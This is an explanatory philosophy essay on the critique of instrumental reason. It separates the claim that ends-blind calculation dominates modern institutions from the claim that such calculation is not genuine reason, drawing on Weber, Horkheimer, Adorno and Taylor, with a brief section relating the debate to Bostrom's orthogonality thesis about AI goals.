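# The critique of instrumental reason: a claim about modern institutions and a claim about what reason is

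## What is instrumental reason, and which two claims do its critics make?

Instrumental reason, or instrumental rationality, is the capacity to find effective means to given ends. A traveller who wants to be in Lisbon by Friday and books the only train that gets there in time is using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats it as a part of practical rationality (rationality in deciding what to do) that almost no theory could leave out. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) says its measure of success is maximum efficiency, the best ratio of cost to output.

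Instrumental reason is reasoning about how to achieve ends efficiently, without considering whether those ends are worth pursuing. For about a century, a line of philosophers and sociologists, most of them German, has criticized it, making two claims. The first is that instrumental reason is real, works, and dominates modern institutions. The second is that it is not reason in the full sense. A reader can accept either claim without the other, but the critics often obscure this by using the word "reason" in both claims without always meaning the same thing by it.

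Later critics took much of their picture of modern society from the sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who from about 1904 until his death traced the spread of calculation through business, law and administration. The most famous attack is *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno began in American exile in 1942 and published in 1947. Horkheimer directed the Institute of Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School of social philosophy, and Adorno was his collaborator there. Also in 1947, Horkheimer published his own book in English, based on lectures at Columbia University. Its later German title translates as "On the Critique of Instrumental Reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* notes. Martin Heidegger, who was well outside the Frankfurt School, published his essay on technology in 1954. Herbert Marcuse, a member of the school,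 published *One-Dimensional Man* in 1964. Jürgen Habermas, a generation younger, spent much of the period from the late 1960s to 1981 trying to rescue the critique from what he saw as its excesses.

### A freight office that carries anything

The clerks in a hypothetical freight office at a port know the rates for ship, rail and road, which warehouses have room and which customs posts are slow. They combine small consignments so that no truck leaves half empty, and they deliver cargo at the lowest cost anyone in the trade can manage. They ship insulin and land mines with the same punctuality. The order form has boxes for weight, volume and destination but not for what the cargo is for, and no clerk has ever asked.

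A second office across the street has the same tables and equally good clerks, but its manager reads every order and turns some customers away. Both offices have instrumental reason, but only the first is a case of *ends-blind rationality*, which is instrumental reason used without assessing the ends it serves. The critics object to an office that has only rate tables, not to the tables themselves.

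The clerks in the blind office do weigh aims of a kind when they consider whether a second warehouse would pay for itself or whether to give up a slow rail line. But these are still questions about means, since the warehouse matters only for the deliveries. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) makes this point about subjective reason, his term for reason as a tool of the subject's own purposes. It can rank two aims only if both serve a third, which makes them means to that third aim. He contrasts it with objective reason, a standard that older philosophers believed they could find in reality itself and by which they judged purposes as well as procedures. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics (1995)* uses the contrast to separate working out how to satisfy one's preferences from working out which preferences one ought to have.

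### The claim about institutions

The descriptive claim is that ends-blind rationality exists, is effective, and dominates modern institutions. Its three parts need different evidence.

One freight office would be enough to prove that instrumental reason exists. Its clerks do have an end they endorse, the fee, but their skill serves the delivery, and wanting the fee is different from assessing the delivery.

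Effectiveness means that the office meets the targets it accepts. In his 1941 essay *End of Reason*, Horkheimer grants both existence and effectiveness. He sums up reason in its current sense as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends" and calls it as indispensable to modern warfare as it had always been to business. But existence doesn't guarantee effectiveness. Clerks who do not know that a crate contains fresh fish may save money by routing it through a hot port and deliver something nobody wants. Customers rarely spell out everything they care about, and an agent who knows the purpose can often fill the gap. An ends-blind office should therefore handle coal very well but fish rather worse.

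Dominance is the largest part of the claim and the hardest to establish. Taylor describes a widespread fear that efficiency or cost-benefit analysis will settle matters that other criteria ought to settle, and he cites risk assessments that put dollar values on human lives. This can happen, he says, because market conditions may force a manager into a maximizing strategy she thinks destructive, and rules may force a bureaucrat into a decision he knows is senseless. In the port, the office that refuses some cargo would lose trade to its rival until its manager gave up reading the orders. Both offices would then be ends-blind in practice, although one manager sees the ends perfectly well. Taylor thinks critics overrate these pressures, because institutions can change and people keep some freedom to deliberate about ends.

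Evidence that instrumental reason dominates modern institutions calls for two cautions. Horkheimer and Adorno say in their preface that they worked from social phenomena in America in the 1930s and 1940s, which is a narrow base for a verdict on modernity. Evidence that an institution calculates also doesn't show that it ignores ends, since an office can be thoroughly rule-bound and still consider what its work is for. *Disenchantment and Modernity* quotes a description of bureaucracy that includes ends among the things that dominate it: "rules, means, ends, and matter-of-factness."

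### The claim about reason

The normative claim is that ends-blind rationality falls short of genuine reason. Critics make it at three strengths.

In its mildest form, the claim about what reason is holds that rationality is incomplete if it doesn't assess ends. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) defines practical reason as the human capacity to resolve by reflection the question of what one is to do. A clerk who has worked out the cheapest route for the mines has done part of that work, possibly very well, but has not resolved whether to send them. Horkheimer finds this view in the philosophical tradition from Plato to German idealism, which treated subjective reason as "only a partial, limited expression" of a wider rationality. But *Rationality, instrumental* (Way 2012) reports the suggestion that being rational in one's actions is simply being instrumentally rational, in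 which case the clerk has left nothing out. That suggestion also implies that acting morally will not always be rational.

A stronger version is that ends-blind rationality defeats itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction of Horkheimer, subjective reason serves self-preservation. As that drive crowds out everything else, people lose any idea of why the thing they are preserving matters, until preserving it is their only aim. The freight office can fall into the same pattern if its manager lowers costs to win customers, wins customers to stay in business, and stays in business to go on lowering costs. Each calculation may be correct, but the office has lost track of having any aim for them to serve. Delivering the mines to people who lay them in the harbour would be self-defeating in a cruder way, because it would frustrate an aim the office really has.

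In its strongest form, the claim is that rationality blind to ends is not reason at all. Philosophers who come close to this tend to make a slightly weaker claim. Kurt Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, names Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On their view, the clerk who looks up the cost of various routes in his rate tables is still reasoning, but theoretically rather than practically. Horkheimer, too, calls subjective reason a type of reason when he introduces it.

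Neither the descriptive nor the normative claim entails that ends-blind rationality is harmful. An effective and dominant capacity advances whatever ends people give it, as when the office saves the lives of diabetics on Monday. To conclude that the capacity is harmful, a critic needs a further premise about which ends it serves or what it pushes aside. Taylor calls the widening scope of instrumental reason liberating in one way, because once people stopped regarding their social arrangements as sacred, they could redesign them for the happiness of individuals. Incompleteness doesn't imply harm either, since a rate table is incomplete but hurts nobody while it sits unused. Someone can also regard the Tuesday delivery as monstrous without finding a flaw in the clerks' reasoning, because they object only to what the clerks were willing to carry.

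### Four positions

Two claims are logically independent if a person can consistently accept both, reject both, or accept either one alone. The table describes the view that results in each case.

| | Accepts the normative claim | Rejects the normative claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the descriptive claim** | Offices like the blind one are common, efficient and in charge. What goes on in them is at best a fragment of reason. | Offices like the blind one are common, efficient and in charge. Their clerks reason as well as anyone can, because ends come from desire, custom or decision, and reason has no verdict on them. |
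| **Rejects the descriptive claim** | An office that never considered ends would fall short of reason. But few offices are like that, or those that are do badly, and real institutions argue about their purposes all the time. | An office that never considered ends could be perfectly rational. As it happens such offices are rare or inefficient, and institutions run mostly on habit, loyalty and bargaining. |

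Horkheimer belongs at the top left. He places Weber at the top right because, in his reading, Weber did not conceive of any rationality by which people could judge one end better or worse than another. Whether he read Weber correctly is a separate question. The bottom row contains different views, since a person can reject the descriptive claim by rejecting any one of its three parts. For example, someone who thinks that offices that do not evaluate ends are everywhere but ineffective belongs in the same cell as someone who thinks that there are hardly any such offices.

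All four views are consistent because the normative claim sets a standard for what counts as reason, while the descriptive claim is about how modern institutions work. A definition of a fair trial can be correct even in a country that has no courts. A thousand more freight offices would strengthen the case that instrumental reason dominates modern institutions, but they would not help settle whether the clerks' skill counts as reason.

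If ends-blind rationality always defeated itself by frustrating the aims it served, as in the mined harbour, it would not be effective, so this strong version of the normative claim would contradict part of the descriptive claim. A critic who wants to hold both claims has to say where the success stops and the failure starts. The office might succeed with each delivery but fail over a decade, or each firm might succeed while the port as a whole declines. The critic can also rely on the circular kind of self-defeat, which can occur even if every delivery is on time.

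### When the two claims conflict

The two claims can sound contradictory, because the descriptive claim is that reason rules the modern office and the normative claim is that what rules it is not reason. They contradict each other only if "reason" has the same sense in both, and rationality that does not assess ends qualifies as reason under the descriptive claim but not under the normative one. Under milder versions of the normative claim, it does qualify, as a fragment of reason that can exist and work well, for example in running a port.

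Even at its strongest, the conflict between the two claims disappears once the meaning of "reason" is fixed. If "reason" means skill in choosing means, the clerks have it, and the normative claim is false by definition. If it means judgement of both ends and means, the clerks lack it, and the descriptive claim has to be restated without the word. It can be restated, with no loss of meaning, as the claim that people in modern institutions mostly choose effective means to ends that they do not assess.

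The word "reason" has long been ambiguous. In his 1941 essay Horkheimer quotes John Locke's remark that it can mean clear principles, clear deductions from them, and sometimes the cause, "particularly the final cause", meaning the purpose for which a thing exists. Horkheimer adds that people still count all of these as rational except the final cause. Recent philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality separates what would make a person's attitudes coherent from what the person has reason to do. Its example is a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else and knows which button starts one. If he decides to press it, his attitudes are coherent. He ought to press it if what people ought to do depends on their strongest desires, but presumably ought not to if it depends on what has value independently of anyone's desires.

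Both parties to that dispute agree on what the madman wants and on how well the button serves it. They disagree about whether anything beyond his desires bears on what he ought to do, so neither is confused about a word. Distinguishing the senses of "reason" therefore shows which part of the normative claim needs an argument, without making the claim trivial.

### The substitution test

A simple procedure shows whether a particular argument depends on the ambiguity.

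1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion, and mark every "reason", "rational" and "irrational".
2. Put "skill with means" in all the marked places. Check whether the premises are still believable and whether the conclusion follows.
3. Go back to the original, put "judgement of ends and means" in all the marked places, and check again.
4. If at least one of the two versions passes, the argument survives. If the premises are believable only when different premises get different phrases, the argument fails. It has moved from one claim to the other by changing the sense of "reason" unannounced. Call that move *the slide*.

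Here is an argument that survives:

An office that works by reason alone will carry any cargo a customer pays for. Some customers pay to send land mines, so such an office will carry them.

If "reason" means "skill with means" in both places, the opening premise describes the blind office fairly and the conclusion follows. If it means "judgement of ends and means", the premise is false, because an office with such judgement would refuse some orders. The first reading is enough to make the argument sound, but only as an argument about skill, so it doesn't support a conclusion about judgement.

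Now one that fails:

> The freight office works by reason. Whoever works by reason asks what the cargo is for. Nobody in the freight office asks. So reason in the freight office has turned into its opposite.

If "reason" means skill with means throughout, the second premise is false, because the clerks are extremely skilled and never ask. If it means judgement of ends and means throughout, the first premise is false, because the office lacks that judgement. The three premises cannot all be true under any single sense, because the first two together imply that the clerks do ask. The argument seems paradoxical because it uses "reason" in the narrow sense in one sentence and the wide sense in the next. Separating the senses leaves a more ordinary claim, that skill with means has grown in the office and judgement of ends has not. That may be true and may be alarming, but it describes one capacity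 outgrowing another rather than anything turning into its opposite.

The substitution test adapts a familiar technique. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute merely verbal when nothing important in the subject depends on how people use the word. To find out, he bars the contested term and sees whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Yudkowsky (2008) recommends much the same method in *Taboo Your Words*, a blog post now on the discussion site LessWrong. The substitution test differs because it provides two fixed replacements and checks whether an argument holds together, rather than whether a dispute has any substance.

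This test has limits. The writer Julian Sanchez, who uses a similar strategy, warns that some terms are intrinsically normative and that nobody can usefully eliminate them. "Judgement of ends" is an example. Judging ends means judging them well or badly, so the phrase only moves the evaluation to another word. A follower of Horkheimer might make a deeper objection, that the two phrases assume skill with means and judgement of ends are separate things, while Horkheimer holds that the subjective and objective aspects of reason were both present from the outset. If they are aspects of one capacity, a person who splits the word has already taken sides. This objection is fair, and it means that a failed test shows which premise is missing but should not be treated as a refutation. An author who wants to say that reason has turned against itself has to argue that the skill and the judgement belong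 to a single capacity, because using one word for both does not establish that they do.

### Thick concepts and the orthogonality thesis

People may care about whether something is called "rational" partly because the word praises as well as describes. Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it does both. Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985, and the standard examples include "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that to call an act selfish is to count it as bad in some way, but that an act qualifies only if the agent put herself ahead of others. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" carry much less description. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation belongs to a thick word's meaning or only to the way people normally use it. They also discuss related "dual character" concepts, such as "artist".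 Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist by one standard but may fail to be one by another, which concerns what artists ought to be or do. If "rational" works in either of these ways, the slide becomes easier to understand. Calling the freight office rational sounds like praise, so a critic who does not want to praise it feels some pressure to withdraw the description too.

The *orthogonality thesis* comes from the literature on advanced artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system could be brilliant in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for some exceptions: a very simple system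 may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely a given goal is or how easy it would be to build a system that has it. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and called this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that. The man may still plan flawlessly, and Bostrom has in effect defined intelligence as skill with means before starting to argue.

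Opposing sides in debates about AI each cite one of the two claims. People who worry about very capable systems cite the descriptive claim. They argue that if human beings can organise great skill in the service of ends that nobody has examined, a machine might combine such skill with a bad goal. People who think this worry is confused cite the normative claim. They argue that a system that pursued an absurd goal without ever questioning it would not be intelligent, so a truly intelligent machine could not be dangerous in that way. Bostrom allows that such a system might not be fully rational. He replies that cognitive systems can fail to meet substantial normative criteria and still be very powerful, and that skill with means is the concept to use in predicting what they would do.

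## Did Max Weber say that instrumental rationality is defective?

Max Weber did not call calculation a defective kind of reason. He is the usual source for the picture of a modern world run by calculation, and he did call some features of that world irrational, but he held that nothing is irrational except from a particular point of view. He also thought that reason could not settle which ultimate values were right. Critics who wanted to claim that instrumental rationality is defective had to find support elsewhere.

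Most of the evidence is in *Economy and Society*, the unfinished work that his widow, Marianne Weber, published in 1921–22. In it Weber draws two distinctions between kinds of rationality. Readers often treat them as one, which makes his views seem much closer to those of his later critics than they were.

### Four types of social action

The first distinction sorts what individuals do by what guides them.

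- *Instrumentally rational* action: the person weighs means, side effects and competing ends against one another.
- *Value-rational* action: the person acts for the sake of an absolute value, such as duty, honour or a religious call, whatever the consequences.
- *Affectual* action: emotion guides the person.
- *Traditional* action: habit does.

Suppose the manager of the more careful freight office refuses a shipment of land mines. If she refuses because she thinks the trade is wrong, whatever the consequences for her, her action is value-rational. If she refuses because she has worked out that the mines would scare off the insulin makers, it is instrumentally rational. She might also refuse out of rage, or because her father always did. Weintraub and Soares (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, point out that these are pure types, that real conduct nearly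 always mixes them, and that Weber did not claim his list was complete.

As Ian Angus explains in *Disenchantment and Modernity*, Weber's instrumentally rational person considers how important her ends are and may drop one when she sees what she would have to give up for it. She can settle conflicts between ends by appeal to an absolute value, or she can take her wants as given and rank them by urgency. She resembles the blind clerks only in the second case. Weber had a separate word, *technique*, for reasoning that takes the end as given and looks only for the most efficient means. A critic who borrows "instrumentally rational" from Weber and uses it to mean "blind to ends" has therefore narrowed the term.

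### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber also distinguishes between two ways of rating an economy, a legal system or an administration. Talcott Parsons explains the economic version in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the 1947 English translation of the first part of *Economy and Society*. *Formal rationality* is the extent to which people can calculate accurately and act on the results. *Substantive rationality* is the extent to which the economy provides adequately for a population, judged by some system of values, while respecting that system's ethical norms.

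A grain market in a famine can have very high formal rationality. Every merchant knows the exact price of wheat and can plan his purchases, while people without money starve. The market's substantive rationality depends on who is judging. Anyone who thinks a food market should feed people will rate it very low, but someone who cares only that owners may sell to whomever they like might have no complaint.

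In a passage quoted in *Introduction. For a sociology of rationalization* (Bezes, Billows and colleagues, 2021), Weber wrote that the two rationalities "are always in principle separate things", and he added that they often coincide in practice. When they conflict, the cause is the conditions that make exact calculation possible, of which Parsons lists three. First, reliable prices come from competition, and nobody can guarantee that its outcome will be fair. Second, exact accounting needs free markets and a disciplined workforce. Third, producers respond to what people can pay for, which may differ greatly from what people need.

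### Why the two distinctions must stay apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) pairs instrumentally rational action with formal rationality, and value-rational action with substantive rationality, and gives each pair a single name. Jon Elster warns against this pairing in his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*, edited by Turner (2000). He says the types of action apply to individuals, while formal and substantive rationality are properties of institutions.

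Formal rationality is not the same as instrumental rationality, and substantive rationality is not the same as value rationality. A judge in a formally rational court decides whether the facts of a case fall under a general rule, which is not a choice of means to an end. A ministry that aims for a certain distribution of income is substantively rational, but it has to pay close attention to consequences, which a value-rational person ignores. Elster also separates the character of an institution from the motives of its staff. The officials in a formally rational office may all follow the rules from a sense of duty, which is value-rational, or they may follow them because they want promotion.

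Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, sees a closer connection. He treats substantive rationality as an expression of the human capacity for value-rational action, and his examples include friendship and Calvinism. This fits ways of life well, since people often adopt them for the sake of the values in them. Elster's view is more convincing for economies and ministries, since Weber judges those by their results.

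A reader who treats the two distinctions as one will take every new rule book as proof that people have stopped thinking about ends, and will overlook rule-bound offices where people still think about what their work is for.

### Capital accounting and command over workers

Weber's best example of conflict between formal and substantive rationality is the capitalist firm. The firm uses *capital accounting*, which means it values its assets in money at the start and end of a period and compares the totals. Weber thought this was the most formally rational kind of economic activity, because the owner can judge everything the firm does by its effect on one figure.

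The owner can plan by that figure only if he can predict his costs, and workers with rights make costs harder to predict. Suppose the freight office is considering a night shift that would bring in 1,000 euros. If the owner decides that twelve dockers will work it at 60 euros each, the shift costs 720 euros and earns 280. But if the dockers hold their jobs by right and choose the size of the crew, they may decide that they need eighteen people to work safely. The shift then costs 1,080 euros and loses 80. The owner can't know which cost to enter until the dockers decide.

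In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber gives several reasons why owners gained command over their workforces. Managers who can choose their workers and decide how to use them usually achieve greater technical efficiency. Firms also find it easier to borrow when workers have no established rights over the business. But efficiency isn't his whole explanation, since owners also had more bargaining power simply because they had property. He concludes that "the maximum of formal rationality in capital accounting" is possible only if workers are under management's authority, and he calls this an element of "substantive irrationality" in the modern economic order.

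Something can be substantively irrational only by some standard, and Weber does not name one in that sentence, so it is less of a verdict against capitalism than it sounds. Whether readers agree that the arrangement is irrational will depend on whether they think workers should control their own labour or owners should command it. Weber was not recommending socialism as the cure either, since he wrote that a rationally organised socialist economy would leave the workers just as separated from the means of production and would expropriate the private owners too.

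Weber found a further substantive irrationality in the way firms choose their managers. A firm that separates ownership from management can hire whoever is best at making a profit, which is formally rational. But shareholders keep the power to appoint managers, and they may be speculators who want a quick gain or banks with other business interests. Weber counts such interests as outside the firm if they are not primarily oriented to its long-run profitability. The standard for calling the result irrational is easier to identify here, because it is the firm's own aim. This is the closest Weber comes to the version of the normative claim on which ends-blind rationality defeats itself. But he is describing a problem that can arise in companies with outside shareholders, and he draws no conclusion about reason in general.

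### Why bureaucracy displaces its rivals

Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the core of Weber's model of bureaucracy as a disciplined hierarchy of professional officials who hold their posts on merit and apply rules impersonally. The model is an *ideal type*, a deliberately one-sided picture that a researcher compares with real cases, and "ideal" here does not mean "desirable".

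Weber explained the spread of bureaucracy by its technical superiority over other kinds of administration. He compared the difference between a fully developed bureaucracy and its predecessors to that between a machine and production by hand. In *Economy and Society* he credits bureaucracy with precision, speed, continuity, knowledge of the files and low costs, among other advantages. Because officials keep files, a new official can pick up a case where the last one left off. Because the rules are fixed, a merchant can know what a permit will require, whichever official handles it. In a chain of command, a superior can settle disputes that local notables, running a town in their spare time, would have to negotiate.

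Kalberg notes that Weber was well aware of red tape, and that his claim compared bureaucracy with older forms of rule such as feudalism, in which a lord could grant favours to people he liked. A bureaucracy can be slow and maddening but still much more dependable than that.

The word "technical" also limits Weber's claim. An office with better technique does more with the same resources, whatever it is doing. He observed that an enemy occupying a country can keep its bureaucracy running smoothly by replacing only the top officials. The clerks in the blind freight office would presumably adapt to a new owner just as easily. But Weber's model of bureaucracy includes officials who think about their office's purposes as well as officials who merely apply rules. In a passage that Elster quotes, he says that a system of debatable reasons stands behind every bureaucratic act, "either subsumption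 under a norm, or a weighing of ends and means".

### "Irrational" from whose point of view?

Weber explained what he meant by "irrational" in a footnote he added in 1920 when revising *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), his study of how Protestant belief helped to form the capitalist way of life. The economist Lujo Brentano had objected that Puritan discipline rationalized life in the service of an irrational way of living. Weber agreed, but did not consider this an objection. He wrote that nothing is irrational in itself, but only from a specific rational standpoint. In Kalberg's translation, a hedonist will call every ascetic irrational even if the ascetic has "rationalized" his life by the measure of his own ultimate values.

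In the main text of *The Protestant Ethic*, for example, Weber describes a businessman who exists for the sake of his business instead of the other way round, and says that this is irrational from the viewpoint of personal happiness. The freight manager who cuts costs only so that she can go on cutting them lives this way, but Weber claims less about her than Horkheimer does. Her life will look senseless to someone who wants to be happy, but a Puritan who believes that God has called people to their work may find nothing wrong with it.

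Under this rule, the strongest form of the normative claim does not follow from Weber's findings. Weber calls something irrational only by some standard, whereas the critics claim that ends-blind rationality falls short of reason itself. To get from "this factory is irrational by an egalitarian standard" to "this factory falls short of reason", a critic has to add that reason itself requires the egalitarian standard. Weber could not add that, because he held that reason cannot settle ultimate values.

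Weber could have accepted weaker criticisms. People can be irrational from their own standpoint by frustrating their own aims, so the rule lets him agree that some institution defeats itself. He could also agree that calculation leaves out much that people care about. But he could not accept that leaving it out is a failure of reason regardless of what anyone values. Horkheimer, who said in a footnote that his concept of subjective reason resembled Weber's to a degree, was therefore broadly right to count Weber among those who think reason cannot determine ultimate ends.

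Kalberg shows, however, that Weber gave reasoning a considerable role in shaping values. Priests and philosophers turned scattered beliefs into consistent doctrines, and some of those doctrines changed how whole societies lived. But a doctrine can be consistent and still be one that nobody ought to follow, and Weber thought that science could not decide whether the Sermon on the Mount was superior to any other set of values.

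The rule is itself a thesis about reason. A follower of Horkheimer can reject it and argue that some standpoints are better than others by a standard that binds everyone, but they would be arguing against Weber and could not cite him in support.

### The iron cage

The last pages of *The Protestant Ethic* have a very different tone. The Puritans wanted to work in a calling, Weber writes, but modern people have no choice. Concern for material goods has become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel, which Parsons translated as "iron cage". Weber says nobody knows who will live in it. New prophets may appear, old ideas may be reborn, or there may be only "mechanized petrification". If that happens, he writes, one could truly call the last people of this development "Specialist without spirit, sensualist without heart" (in the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).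 They would be a nullity that imagined it had reached an unprecedented level of humanity.

At that point Weber breaks off. He says that he has entered the world of judgements of value and of faith, which should not burden a purely historical study.

Weber's idea of neutrality did not require him to keep his values to himself. In a methodological essay of 1904, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks scholars to distinguish empirical knowledge from value-judgement, but he also speaks of "the practical duty to stand up for our own ideals". By that rule, an author may condemn the modern specialist if he makes clear that he is making a value-judgement, as Weber does.

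This defence is still rather convenient, because Weber gives the warning only after the condemnation and the image of the iron cage have influenced the reader. It would be fairer to say that he admits his lapse from neutrality than that he avoids one.

In his lines about the future inhabitants of the cage, Weber mourns a type of person and a loss of freedom. The words "reason" and "rational" do not appear there, so the substitution test has nothing to replace. The loss of freedom is also only half of his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calculable surroundings also make it easier for people to carry out their own plans, although the same people may end up as cogs in a machine. Someone could fully share Weber's grief and still think that the specialists reason perfectly well.

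### Were Weber's terms neutral?

Arnold Eisen argued in 1978 that Weber's vocabulary of rationality is both confused and not neutral. The charge of confusion is hard to deny. Kalberg, who defends Weber, admits that Weber frequently left out the adjective needed to show which kind of rationality he meant, and that his scattered discussions are "more likely to mystify than to illuminate".

Kalberg addresses this by sorting the uses into four types. Besides formal and substantive rationality, he distinguishes practical rationality, the everyday pursuit of one's own interests, and theoretical rationality, the effort to master the world through abstract concepts. The sociologist Rogers Brubaker instead finds three themes: growing knowledge, impersonality and control. Bezes and colleagues count at least five dimensions in the work of recent scholars. These schemes are useful, but careful readers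 keep arriving at different numbers, which suggests that they are imposing some of the order on Weber's work.

Weber also used "irrational" in a way that the footnote does not cover. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, he proposed first working out what traders would have done without the influence of emotion, and then treating their fear as the cause of the difference. A frightened trader is hardly defending a rival set of ultimate values, as the ascetic is against the hedonist. Parsons objects that starting from a rational model led Weber to think too much in terms of rational and irrational, so that emotions and plain mistakes both become "irrational factors". This supports what Eisen says about confusion. It is weaker evidence of bias, because Weber presented the procedure as a convenience for analysis and did not say that people ought to act like the model.

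Commentators have accused Weber of opposite biases. Marcuse thought that Weber had identified capitalism's formal rationality with reason itself. Kalberg replies that Weber's research doesn't imply a wish to extend or restrict rationalization. Kalberg's description fits Weber's definitions and comparative studies, but not the last pages of *The Protestant Ethic*.

The political philosopher Leo Strauss made the more radical objection, in *Natural Right and History* (1953), that a social scientist cannot describe human affairs properly without evaluating them. Someone who gave a factual account of a concentration camp but refused to use the word "cruelty" would leave out something every reader could see. Strauss's point is that thick concepts such as "cruel" are often the accurate ones. He also called Weber's position a "noble nihilism", as Angus reports in *Disenchantment and Modernity*, because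 it leaves science unable to provide any values to live by.

Strauss is persuasive about phrases like "specialist without spirit", which seems to have little content apart from its contempt. But much of Weber's account can be restated in neutral language. An admirer and an enemy of bureaucracy could both check whether an office keeps files, charges everyone the same fee and handles more cases per official than its predecessor did. And even if Strauss is right about everything, he has shown only that Weber passed judgement on modern life, not that Weber thought skill with means fell short of reason. Indeed, part of Strauss's complaint was that Weber denied that reason has the authority to judge ends.

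### How much of the descriptive claim is Weber's?

Weber plainly says that instrumental reason is effective, at least compared with the alternatives. He also gives examples of ends-blind rationality, such as officials who go on working for an occupying army. His view of its dominance is more complicated. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he describes a mechanism that could produce dominance in the economy, where owners who calculate more exactly have an advantage over competitors who calculate less well. In Kalberg's summary, formally rational calculation goes ahead even where it violates people's ethical standards. Weber also thought that industrial societies could not do without bureaucracy.

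However, Weber thought that calculation had advanced unevenly. Kalberg recalls his observation that highly rationalized law developed in ancient Rome and passed to the Catholic countries of southern Europe, while England, the first country to industrialize, did not adopt it. Weber also thought that other concerns persisted alongside formal rationality. In law, as Bezes and colleagues emphasise, he saw ethical and political demands repeatedly interfere with lawyers' tidy systems, and he thought that some irrational elements, such as the right to pardon, would always remain. On Parsons's reading, Weber expected the effects of free markets to provoke interference with them, possibly enough to undermine the market system itself.

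Weber, then, asserts that calculable procedure is dominant, but only with these qualifications. The critics go further in their descriptive claim that people in modern institutions mostly do not assess the ends they serve. Weber feared something like this, and in the iron cage passage he imagined a future in which it had come true. But he also named two other possible futures and said that nobody knew which would arrive.

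## How do Horkheimer and Adorno pass from one claim to the other?

Horkheimer and Adorno move from the claim about institutions to the claim about reason in two ways. First, they slide between two meanings of "reason", writing sentences in which the word starts out meaning skill in choosing means and ends up meaning judgement of ends. Second, they argue that skill in choosing means, without judgement of ends, fails even as a way of choosing means. If that argument worked, the sentences would be harmless shorthand for it. It only partly works, so it matters whether the sentences can be defended in some other way.

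Three texts contain most of the evidence. The earliest is Horkheimer's 1941 essay *The End of Reason*. The second is *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer and Adorno circulated as a typescript in 1944. The third is the first chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, where Horkheimer covers some of the same material in plainer English.

### Reason as unreason

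In the 1941 essay, Horkheimer tells a story of decline. Philosophers once credited reason with knowledge of eternal ideas and with the authority to order human affairs. Sceptics then used the rationalists' own standards of clarity to reject its contents, among them innate ideas and final causes, as superstition. Little remained except the skill of fitting means to ends. Horkheimer writes that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks, that they were rational enough to build them, and that others should be rational enough to give in. Near the end he concludes that "The new order of Fascism is Reason revealing itself as unreason."

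That sentence does badly on the substitution test. If "reason" means skill with means, the sentence implies that the fascists lacked the skill that built the tanks. If it means judgement of ends and means, the sentence implies that fascism displays such judgement, although Horkheimer has just spent twenty pages describing its disappearance. The sentence sounds true only if "reason" means skill and "unreason" means a lack of judgement, so it slides from one sense of reason to the other.

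The step from one claim to the other would work if the skill that built the tanks also destroyed whatever its owners were using it to protect. It would then fail as a skill, and "unreason" would mean a failure of "reason" in the same sense of the word. Horkheimer believes something like this, which is why the argument that reason defeats itself matters so much to him.

In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer writes, "Having given up autonomy, reason has become an instrument." "Reason" can't refer here to skill with means alone, which was always an instrument, or to judgement of ends alone, which would no longer be judgement if it became one. But Horkheimer could mean that people once had a single capacity that covered both ends and means, and that they now use only half of it. The capacity would persist through the change, as a building does when a monastery becomes a hotel. On this reading "reason"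 keeps one meaning throughout, but the sentence is a historical claim and needs historical evidence.

The move from one claim to the other is easy to miss because all three texts write about reason as if it were a person, saying that it gives things up, destroys itself and renounces its tasks. In 1941 Horkheimer reported that recent logicians regarded phrases such as "duty demands" as leftovers of animism, and that they objected in the same way to saying that reason can "make discoveries". He meant this as a sign of how far reason's reputation had fallen, but the logicians' objection is also useful for reading him. With people as the subject, "reason has become an instrument" becomes "people no longer use thinking to decide what to aim at", and a reader can then ask which people, and since when.

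### What did people lose, if reason never ruled?

Shortly before he says that reason has become an instrument, Horkheimer concedes that it "has never really directed social reality". Rulers did not govern by the objective reason that philosophers believed in. He had been blunter in 1941, when he wrote that the upper classes had a single rational criterion, whether a policy would preserve their privileges. The great decisions of history differed in how far-sighted they were, not in their ends.

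So Horkheimer thinks we have lost the idea that reason may judge how people live, whether or not anyone obeys. He can't mean that institutions once served good ends and then stopped. A court whose verdicts nobody enforces prevents no more crimes than a court that has closed, but a victim can still get a ruling from it that someone wronged her. According to Horkheimer, statements about justice used to have this kind of standing, but now the statement that freedom is better than oppression sounds as meaningless as the statement that an egg is better than milk. He concludes that if powerful economic groups find a dictatorship useful and have a real chance of setting one up, nobody can offer them an objection based on reason. They would be foolish to hold back unless their own interests were at risk.

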